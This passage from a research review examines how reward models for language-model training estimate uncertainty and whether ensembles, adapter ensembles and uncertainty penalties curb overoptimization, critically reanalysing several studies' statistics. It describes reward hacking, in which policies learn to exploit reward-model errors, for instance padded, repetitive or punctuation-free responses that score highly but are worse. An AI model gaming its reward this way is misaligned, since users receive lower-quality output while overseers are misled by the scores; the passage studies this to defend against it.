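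To find out, Gleave and Irving replaced the annotators with an oracle, a reward model trained on all the human comparisons. They treated the oracle's probabilities as the truth, sampled labels from them, and trained new ensembles on a subset of the comparisons with these labels. This let them measure the error of each prediction directly, as the KL divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's. If both give 80%, the error is zero, whichever label was sampled.

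They ranked the comparisons by error and by variance among the members, then computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones). The correlation was 0.25 with three members, and its highest value was 0.36, with 42. Training the members on different random halves of the data raised it slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

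A correlation of 0.36 means that disagreement gives some information about where the errors are. If error and variance are related the way two jointly normal variables are, then of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time. Flagging the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would catch only about a quarter of the 10% with the largest errors, while random flagging would catch a tenth.

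Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model and stayed close to it. They did not test this. A test would have required several separately pretrained language models. They also extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, although going from three to 42 members raised the correlation by only 0.11. Summarization may also be an unusual case. They note that a similar variance method, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

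### Choosing comparisons for control tasks

Zhou and Biyik later tested active learning on small reward models without pretraining. They compared their subspace method, which keeps a distribution over a few directions in weight space, with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, including running, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. Each reward model had two hidden layers of 64 units. It started with eight labeled comparisons, and the method being tested selected 60 more from a pool of 150,000. Simulated annotators labeled the comparisons and chose the worse motion roughly 5 to 15% of the time.

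Zhou and Biyik chose comparisons by expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures in bits how unpredictable a choice is. If every sampled reward model predicts a 50% chance that the first option is chosen, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero because the predictions don't differ. If half of the models predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, which makes this comparison worth asking about.

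The subspace method's closest competitor keeps a distribution over the last layer alone. It samples that layer's weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a long random walk through the plausible values, while the Laplace approximation would use a normal distribution. The subspace method predicted held-out choices about as well as the last-layer method (p = 0.064 for its small lead) but took 12 minutes instead of 780. It predicted them clearly better than a five-member ensemble, dropout and a Laplace approximation over the whole network.

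To test whether the uncertainty estimates were useful, one has to compare each method with a version of itself that picks comparisons at random, because better predictions don't show this. The table gives the difference between the two versions in the score that Zhou and Biyik used, the normalized area under the curve of held-out log-likelihood plotted against the number of labels.

| Method | Gain over random selection | One-sided p-value |
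|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer Monte Carlo | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The subspace method made the best predictions but gained little from choosing its own comparisons. The ensemble gained the most, partly because it did much worse with random comparisons and so had more room to improve. Its members started from separate random weights, so the result fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining, but the evidence is weak because the tasks, network sizes and rule for choosing comparisons also differed.

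With labels from crowdsourced human annotators, none of the five methods did better than its random version. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a method designed for a single annotator can't represent.

On the one task where calibration was measured, the subspace method had the lowest expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after predictions are grouped by stated probability. The actively trained ensemble had the best Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score also improves when a model separates likely choices from unlikely ones, which may be why different methods did best on the two measures.

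### Confident mistakes on a benchmark

*RewardUQ* tests error detection more directly, by counting how often a reward model is confident and wrong. It compares an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It builds them on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on the Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters further trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout need more compute, so it tests them only up to 4 billion parameters. The three training sets contain about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the test set is RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning.

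The confident-false rate is the share of all test comparisons in which the prediction is confident (the two score intervals do not overlap) but wrong. An example from the appendix of *RewardUQ* shows what this rate adds to accuracy. Two reward models each get 100 of 110 comparisons right:

| | Confident and right | Unconfident and right | Confident and wrong | Unconfident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
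| Model A | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

The confident-false rate is 1.8% for model A and 4.5% for model B. If every unconfident prediction counts as a warning, model A gives a warning for 8 of its 10 errors (80% recall) and model B for 5 of 10 (50%). Precision, the share of warnings that point to real errors, is similar for the two models, at about 12% for A (8 of 68) and 14% for B (5 of 35).

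To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines the counts into one score. With T right and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

Model A scores 0.33 and model B scores 0.52. B scores higher, even though it makes two and a half times as many confident mistakes, because it also makes many more confident correct predictions. This ranking makes sense for picking out reliable training data, but model A may well be the better choice for stopping a policy from exploiting errors.

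The Bayesian last layer scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on the smallest training set. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident, correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident, wrong predictions fell.

The starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of heads, which keep the language model frozen, did much better when they started from Skywork models than from plain Qwen3 models. With Qwen3, they fell behind the adapters and dropout, whose training also changes earlier layers. One would expect this if a general language model's features only weakly encode what people care about. But a Skywork model has also learned from 26 million comparisons, about 400 times as many as the smallest training set contains,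 so some of the improvement probably comes from this extra preference data. The Bayesian last layer's uncertainty calculation doesn't count any of those comparisons.

The methods differed little in calibration. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error stayed below 0.1 with every method. *RewardUQ* also checks the upper and lower bounds on each predicted probability, and the error on this measure was below 0.01. But this measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so a method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly without showing where the reward model is wrong.

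The overlap rule can also classify a prediction as unconfident when all members agree on the difference between two responses. For example, three members might score one response 1, 2 and 3, and another 0, 1 and 2. Every member puts the first response ahead by exactly 1 point, but the intervals of two standard deviations around the means run from 0 to 4 and from −1 to 3. Because these intervals overlap, the prediction counts as unconfident. The members differ only by a constant shift in their scores. *RewardUQ*'s centering penalty reduces these shifts but cannot fully remove them on new prompts.

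*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the effects of policy training. RewardBench's responses are fixed, and nobody selected them for scoring highly on the reward models under test. Even a very low confident-false rate on such responses can be misleading. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a policy's responses is bad but gets a higher score than any good response, with low estimated uncertainty. Best-of-100 sampling would return one of these bad responses 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always would. An uncertainty penalty would not help, because their estimated uncertainty is low.

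### Searching for responses on which models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used an optimizer to look for errors that a fixed benchmark would miss. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second reward model scores low. With R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the other, the policy maximizes

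R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ stays above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, and kept only responses for which this difference was more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.

The targets were three leading reward models, one from Skywork with 27 billion parameters and two from Nvidia with 70 and 340 billion. Four people judged about 50 pairs for each method without knowing where the responses came from. An attack succeeded if the target scored the new response above an ordinary one and the human judges preferred the ordinary one. The success rates were 100% for the Skywork model, 83% for the smaller Nvidia model and 79% for the larger. When Bukharin and colleagues simply trained a policy against each target for three times the best number of steps, the rates were 18 to 24%.

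The responses were often absurd. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation. AI judges did not always detect these flaws. Human judges put the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model at 83%, while Meta's Llama 405B put it at 24%.

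Disagreement alone does not explain these success rates. In a gold-reward simulation, Bukharin and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a response as a success only if it scored above average on the target but extremely low on the gold model. The full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 16% when they weighted the two reward models equally. With λ around 10, the search mostly looks for responses that the second model rates as terrible, and much of the success seems to come from that model being right about them.

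In the same simulation, disagreement between two reward models that differed only in their random seeds had a correlation with gold score of −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative about quality only when it is high, and that penalizing it throughout training may add noise.

The −0.05 is weaker evidence against error detection than it appears, because the gold score measures a response's quality, not the reward model's error. If the gold model and the target both correctly give a poor answer a low score, there is no error to detect. On the adversarial responses, however, the target's scores were about as high as on ordinary ones, so a low gold score usually meant that the target had overrated the response.

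The human success rates of 79 to 100% measure precision, the share of flagged responses that were really worse. They don't measure recall, the share of overrated responses that were flagged. Suppose the target reward model overrates 1,000 of the responses a policy might write, and the second model also overrates 700 of them. A search for disagreement could find the other 300 with 100% precision but only 30% recall. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

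Precision was high enough that the flagged responses could be used as training data without new human labels. Bukharin and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary response, marked the ordinary response as preferred, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and retrained the reward model from scratch. On real preference data, policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps, according to AI judges and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward model. In the gold-reward simulation, peak quality rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality declined less afterward. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another.

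After two rounds of retraining, the search no longer found successful attacks, meaning bad responses that the target scored high and the second model scored low. It would also find none if both models shared the remaining errors.

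## Does penalizing uncertainty stop overoptimization?

An uncertainty estimate that finds only some of a reward model's errors can still help if it finds the ones that optimization would exploit. Penalizing uncertain responses lowers their scores, so the policy gains less from producing them. Most tests of this idea use the gold-reward simulation, where one larger model supplies both the training labels and the measure of true quality.

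### Five reward models in place of one

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in this simulation with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better one. Coste and colleagues then flipped 25% of these labels and trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the resulting data.

For best-of-n sampling, they drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring the answers took about 700 GPU hours. For smaller values of n, they could reuse each prompt's answers by averaging over all subsets of size n. In a pool of N answers, the one ranked i-th from the bottom by learned score is selected from a fraction C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of these subsets, where C counts combinations. With four answers and n = 2, for example, the top answer is selected from half of the subsets.

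In the runs with flipped labels, the gold score never began to fall when the optimizer used the lowest of the five scores or the mean minus the variance penalty, even at n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats). It did fall when the optimizer used the plain mean. All three ensemble methods reached final gold scores up to 75% above the average for a single reward model. Without flipped labels, the gain was about 30%, and Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe within 12,500 samples. The evidence that conservative scoring prevents overoptimization in best-of-n sampling therefore comes mainly from the runs with flipped labels.

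Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. One likely reason is that best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the starting policy writes, while reinforcement learning can make very improbable answers common. Without a KL penalty, both conservative scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score, even when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

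The ensemble's disagreement during training fits this account. When the policy maximized the mean score, the variance among its members' scores grew about 2.5-fold with flipped labels and almost threefold without them. With flipped labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. Validation loss could not replace this measure, because the reward model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

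Five members were enough, even though Gleave and Irving had found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error with as many as 42. They measured it on ordinary summaries, whereas an optimizer selects responses with extreme scores. Bukharin and colleagues later found that disagreement is much more informative about quality for responses selected this way.

### The penalty and the average

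An ensemble can help because averaging cancels some of its members' individual errors, and the penalty then lowers the scores of answers that the members score differently. Coste and colleagues measured how often the gold model scored answers from each final ensemble-trained policy above those obtained with single reward models. The table gives their results with flipped labels, where 50% would mean no improvement.

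| Optimization | Reward model size | Mean of five | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the improvement comes from averaging, and the penalty adds 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points to the win rate. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 7 to 8 points, and with the smallest reward models it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For the 44-million-parameter models, the 75% gain corresponds to a better answer on about 58% of prompts.

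Coste and colleagues used the most successful λ, and for their main comparison they chose the KL weight that gave each method the best final gold score. A developer without a gold model can't choose values this way. Coste and colleagues did find that most reasonable values of λ worked well, which makes the problem less serious in their setting.

### An ensemble of adapters

Zhai and colleagues avoided running five full reward models by using five low-rank adapters on one network, trained with a term that encourages the adapters to differ. They then subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the adapters' scores from the reward.

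They argue that a KL penalty alone is weak where it matters most. During training, the penalty on a sampled response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. If the current policy gives a bad response half its original probability, the logarithm is −0.69, so the penalty is negative and the response gets a small bonus. The KL term therefore can't identify a bad response, while an uncertainty estimate might. The KL penalty still isn't useless, since its average over the policy's responses can't be negative.

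Zhai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using adapters on a 350-million-parameter model as the reward models and a 6-billion-parameter model as the gold model. The policy overoptimized when it maximized the adapters' mean score. Adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated the overoptimization in their runs, which covered four random seeds. Both conditions use the same kind of ensemble, so this comparison isolates the penalty's effect better than their main one, which compares the penalized ensemble with a single conventionally trained reward model.

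The training term that separates the adapters also kept estimated uncertainty rising as optimization continued. Without it, uncertainty rose quickly as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50 and then hardly distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimized policy.

Zhai and colleagues ran a second test on conversations with an assistant, where both the policy and the reward model had 7 billion parameters. The penalized policy again got higher gold scores. The gold model had only 3 billion parameters, but they justified using it on the grounds that it was trained on more comparisons. No human judged the outputs in either test.

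### Penalizing the average response

Zhang and colleagues argue that subtracting a separate penalty from each response's reward can be too cautious. Each penalty is based on the worst plausible reward for that one response, but the worst cases for two responses may require different final-layer weights, and only one set of weights can be right. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single set of plausible weights that gives the policy the lowest average reward, then trains the policy to increase its reward under those weights.

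Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights lie within a distance of 1 of the learned ones. Either response could be overrated by 1, so separate penalties average 1. Yet no single error of length 1 can overrate both by that much. The worst case for the average is an error of 0.71 in each weight, which overrates each response by 0.71. In general, the penalty on the average reward is

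b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where M is the matrix of training features from their last-layer estimate, b sets the size of the plausible region, and g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of some reference responses. The references can be responses that annotators preferred. Subtracting them removes uncertainty that affects the policy and the references equally.

Penalizing the policy's average shift gives less protection against rare errors. Apart from a constant, a single response's share of the penalty is b·zᵀM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g), which depends on whether its features z point in the same direction as the average shift g. If the average has moved only along the first feature and M is diagonal, a response that is extreme in the second feature gets no penalty, however unfamiliar it is. Such responses are penalized only after they become common enough to move the average.

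Zhang and colleagues first used a gold-reward simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model, and 30% of the labels flipped. They turned off the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. Estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between learned and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries, and using five models did not help. Ordinary PPO overoptimized on both summaries and conversations, whereas AdvPO kept the gold score high and stayed closer to the starting policy.

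They then trained reward models on real human comparisons and evaluated the resulting policies on 200 conversation prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided. The table shows AdvPO's wins, ties and losses in percent.

| AdvPO against | Conversations | Summaries |
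|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| The same uncertainty estimate, penalizing each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Three-model ensemble, penalizing each response | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Adapter ensemble, penalizing each response | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses. Most of the original lead seems to come from these references, which are good human-approved summaries, rather than from the uncertainty estimate. The remaining lead, 55 wins against 39 losses, could be chance (p ≈ 0.12 on a sign test). On conversations, AdvPO's 71 wins against 50 losses are slightly stronger evidence (p ≈ 0.07).

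Zhang and colleagues also compared ordinary PPO with a simpler method that penalizes each response by the last-layer estimate. The penalized version won 50 to 30 on summaries, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03). It also won 67 to 54 on conversations, but chance could easily explain that difference. The way they selected final policies may also have helped AdvPO. For PPO, they chose the version with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, which is risky if that reward can be overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty not keep rising.

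### When the gold model shares the error

Of these tests, only Zhang and colleagues' second experiment involved people in judging the outputs. The others rely on gold models, which can overrate the same responses as the reward models they evaluate.

The gold score is q + s, where q is the quality people would see on careful inspection and s is the gold model's own error. A reward model trained on the gold model's labels can learn s along with q, so its score is q + s + e, where e is its additional error. The simulation counts only e as error. For example, a plain answer might have q = 2 and s = 0, and a padded answer q = 1 and s = 2. If optimization moves the policy from the plain answer to the padded one, true quality falls from 2 to 1 but the gold score rises from 2 to 3, so the experiment would record an improvement with no overoptimization.

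How serious this is depends partly on how closely the models are related.

| Experiment | Reward models | Judge of quality | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia, up to 1.3 billion parameters | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7 billion | Judge labeled the training data |
| Zhai and colleagues, summaries | OPT, 350 million | GPT-J, 6 billion | Judge labeled the training data |
| Zhai and colleagues, conversations | Llama 2, 7 billion | SteamSHP-XL, 3 billion | Trained on overlapping human comparisons |
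| Zhang and colleagues, simulation | Llama, 7 billion | Llama or its descendant Vicuna, 13 billion | Judge labeled the training data; same model family |
| Zhang and colleagues, final test | Llama, 7 billion | GPT-4 and human annotators | No shared training labels reported |

The conversation test by Zhai and colleagues differs from a normal gold-reward simulation because they trained the reward models on the original human labels, not on labels from the 3-billion-parameter judge. The judge is another reward model, and some of its training comparisons come from the same source. If the annotators had a consistent bias, the judge and the other reward models could all have learned it.

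Coste and colleagues defend the simulation partly on grounds of cost. They also say that making the gold model much larger than the reward models imitates a real difficulty, because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully. They used openly available models and different data, and reproduced the main trends that Gao and colleagues found with closed models. This suggests that overoptimization in the simulation does not depend on one particular gold model.

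Nobody uses human judges for the whole curve because it would cost too much. Best-of-12,500 sampling on 1,000 prompts produces 12.5 million answers. But checking the conclusion requires judging only the winning answers. At n = 1, 100 and 12,500, that would take 3,000 judgments per method, or 600 with a sample of 200 prompts. The simulation works well for finding methods that fail even when the training labels and the final verdict come from the same source. For a method that passes, a human check of this size would be much more informative than a second gold model.

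Sample answers from Coste and colleagues show why such a check could matter. One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. After reinforcement learning against a single reward model, the policy named Seattle-Tacoma and kept repeating that it was a major hub. The conservative policies, trained on the minimum and on the penalized mean, gave much less repetitive answers, which the paper describes as strong. But one put the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown, so the repetitive answer, which said 10 miles, was the most accurate of the three. A gold model that penalizes repetition but not wrong distances would score the two conservative answers much higher.

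### Changing what the reward model learns

If a reward model relies on length or style, it may be better to keep it from learning that reliance than to penalize its uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dense features of ordinary reward models cause the problem, and that ensembles and penalties treat only its symptoms.

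Their model describes each response by a list of nonnegative factors θ and gives each factor a nonnegative weight Φ. The reward is θᵀΦ. Both θ and Φ have probability distributions instead of fixed values. The distribution over θ represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the distribution over Φ represents epistemic uncertainty about how much each factor counts. The model learns these distributions together with the underlying network, whereas the Bayesian last layer comes after ordinary training. The priors favor values near zero, so that each response uses only a few factors and only a few factors receive much weight.

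Duan and colleagues report that this design substantially reduces overoptimization and makes the reward easier to interpret. The preference for few factors could remove a feature that weakly predicts human choices, but it can't by itself determine which of two equally predictive features the reward uses. In the padding example, a reward that uses only paragraphs is just as sparse as one that uses only points. If training produces the reward based on paragraphs, the approximate distribution over the weights may become narrow around it, and the estimated uncertainty would not reflect the alternative.

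### Good responses that the penalty rejects

A highly uncertain score may still be correct, so a penalty will also lower the scores of some responses that deserve them. Suppose a familiar response has a learned reward of 1 with a variance of 0.01, and an unfamiliar one has a learned reward of 2 with a variance of 2.25. Subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5, gives penalized scores of 0.995 and 0.875, so the familiar response ranks higher even if the unfamiliar one is better.

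Whether this is the right choice depends on how often the learned reward is right about such unfamiliar responses. Suppose the familiar response has a true value of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a true value of 2 when the learned reward is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the learned reward is right for a share p of the unfamiliar responses, their average value is 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 when p is above two thirds. A penalty that favors the familiar response therefore loses 0.7 points on average at p = 0.9 and gains 1.1 at p = 0.3.

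Optimization changes p. Early in training, an unfamiliar response may be better than anything in the training data. After long optimization, a larger share of the high-scoring unfamiliar responses will have scored well because the reward model overrates them. A fixed λ can therefore be too strict at the start of training and too lenient at the end.

Zhai and colleagues' uncertainty penalty raised the gold score but lowered the learned reward. They suggest that it discouraged unfamiliar responses whether or not these were good, and they list excessive caution about high-quality responses near the training distribution as a limitation. Coste and colleagues likewise warn that scoring by the minimum can reduce performance.

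An average gold score can hide the improvements that the penalty misses, because the errors it avoids offset them. A simulation could measure the two separately with little extra work. Every response already has a gold score, so one could count the responses that the penalty moves below a familiar alternative even though their gold scores are higher.

Without gold scores, even choosing the strength of the penalty is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried four values for b² and chose one that kept uncertainty stable late in training while giving a high learned reward on validation prompts. This helps avoid a penalty that is obviously too weak or too strong. But the method relies on the learned reward, whose errors the penalty is meant to guard against, so it can't show whether the policy is missing good responses that the reward model underrates.

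### Ignoring disputed responses

A milder option is to learn nothing from a disputed response. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) tried this with language models that grade responses against a list of written criteria. The experiment tests what an optimizer should do with measured disagreement. But because these judges are not reward models fitted to human comparisons, their disagreement does not directly show where human data run out.

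For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Two judges rate every response from 1 to 5. If their ratings differ by more than a set share of the 4-point range, the response is disputed and gets the average reward of the undisputed ones, so it has no effect on the update. With a threshold of 0.30, ratings of 5 and 2 are disputed, but ratings of 4 and 3 are not. A penalty could instead push a disputed response below average and train the policy to avoid it.

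Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge and 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1. Averaging the two judges' ratings gave 0.307, and also dropping the roughly 5% of responses on which they disagreed most gave 0.347. The best score was 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. That run used DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, dropped the responses with the most disagreement, and gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain of its rating.

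The best combination of judges scored 0.412 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge. Liu and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant over five training runs.

Their comparison of thresholds on 1,000 HealthBench prompts suggests that dropping too much does harm:

| Share of responses dropped | Score |
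|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

At 14%, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, which scored 0.266. But dropping 2% of responses lowers the score by 0.041 points while dropping 5% raises it by 0.016, which is hard to explain if the score depends smoothly on the share dropped. The reported confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out differences between training runs. Those differences could be large enough to explain this pattern, as well as part of the improvement from 0.339 to 0.364.

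GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench answers and was also one of the training judges. Liu and colleagues regraded the answers with a model from a different family, and their method still ranked first. They acknowledge that biases common to both judges remain, and that the filter can discard a case where one judge correctly notices a safety problem and the other misses it. A penalty based on the lower of the two ratings would preserve that warning.

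### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that policies that started out more conservative later exploited the reward model more, a behavior they call reward hacking. In the offline phase, they trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on a fixed set of comparisons using direct preference optimization, in which a parameter β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. They trained three versions, with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. In the online phase, they trained each version further by reinforcement learning on the mean score of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

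The measure of reward hacking was the gap between the learned reward and the accuracy, each divided by its starting value, with the positive gaps added up over online training. As β increased, the total rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

Three totals are very little evidence for a trend, because they would come out in increasing order one time in six even if β had no effect. Sahoo and colleagues report a p-value of zero for the perfect rank correlation, but three points can't support that value. They report no repeated runs for any value of β, although they recommend at least three seeds for future benchmarks.

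The measure itself may have produced some of the difference. Sahoo and colleagues add about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero. At the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. That would happen if the first batch contained no correct answers and accuracy later reached 36%, since 0.36 divided by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ is 3 million. The total includes only positive gaps, so such steps would count as free of reward hacking regardless of what the reward model was doing. The lowest-β policy may therefore have scored well because its first batch happened to contain no correct answers.

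The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the offline phase, because the weight of the KL penalty in the online phase is proportional to β. The three policies therefore differed in how they trained online as well as in how they started. Attributing the result to offline conservatism would require the same online penalty for all three.

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β narrows the range of the policy's responses and so pushes them outside the reward models' training data, where optimization exploits the resulting uncertainty. Their measurements support little of this. After the offline phase, the three policies' outputs had almost the same entropy, 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-β policy's entropy then rose online. Its responses were also closer to the center of the reward models' training data than the low-β policy's were. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β,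 from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, but the large jump in reward hacking came with the small second increase. Sahoo and colleagues also claim that entropy falls as β rises, but in their appendix they derive that it rises or stays the same.

None of the three policies was trained with an uncertainty penalty. Their reward was the plain mean of the ensemble, which had also allowed overoptimization in experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues. The result is therefore about staying close to a starting policy, and it doesn't show whether subtracting the ensemble's disagreement from the reward during online training would have prevented the damage.

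## Why do ensemble members make the same mistakes?

A disagreement penalty helps only if the members of an ensemble overrate different responses. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) tested how far this condition holds for reward models trained on human judgments instead of a gold model's labels. Members overrated different responses, more so when they came from separate pretraining runs, but they also shared some errors, which policies learned to exploit.

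### Twenty-five reward models per task

The experiment covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks, and from labels on whether one text follows from another for the third. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned each of their five pretrained models, which use Google's T5 design, with five random seeds.

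The 25 models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% held-out accuracy on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on conversations and 91.3% on the news task, with standard deviations of only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

The differences were larger once a reward model selected responses. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average reward by its own scoring rose from 0.67 for a single draw to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and models from other runs scored them at 2.35. The gain was therefore 89% as large under models from the same run and 76% as large under models from other runs. The lower figure may still overstate the real gain, since the models from other runs may also be wrong.

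The reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries also grew less similar as reinforcement learning went on, particularly under a weak KL penalty. Pairs from different pretraining runs agreed least. These results support Gleave and Irving's earlier suspicion that shared pretraining makes ensemble members too alike.

### Gains from separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds with ensembles of five models that were pretrained separately. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 model trained on the same human data. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which best-of-n sampling using the ensemble's mean score beat the starting policy (n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for conversations).

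| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Conversations | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Conversations | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Conversations | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

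Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately score 1.1 to 3.6 points higher in every row than ensembles that vary only the fine-tuning seed. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean rarely helped. For the largest models with separate pretraining, it lowered the win rate from 90.0% to 89.5% on summaries and from 81.6% to 79.7% on conversations. Most of the benefit came from averaging, as in the best-of-n experiments by Coste and colleagues.

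In reinforcement learning, separate pretraining made a bigger difference. The next table shows the average reward the larger T5 model assigned to policies trained on conversation data using the smallest reward models. Ensembles again used the mean score.

| KL penalty weight | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
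| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong KL penalty, the single model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble hardly differ. As the penalty weakens and the policy moves further from its starting point, the first two lose nearly all their value, while the pretraining ensemble improves at first and then declines. Separate pretraining therefore delays overoptimization here but doesn't prevent it. With larger reward models, the judge recorded no such decline for pretraining ensembles.

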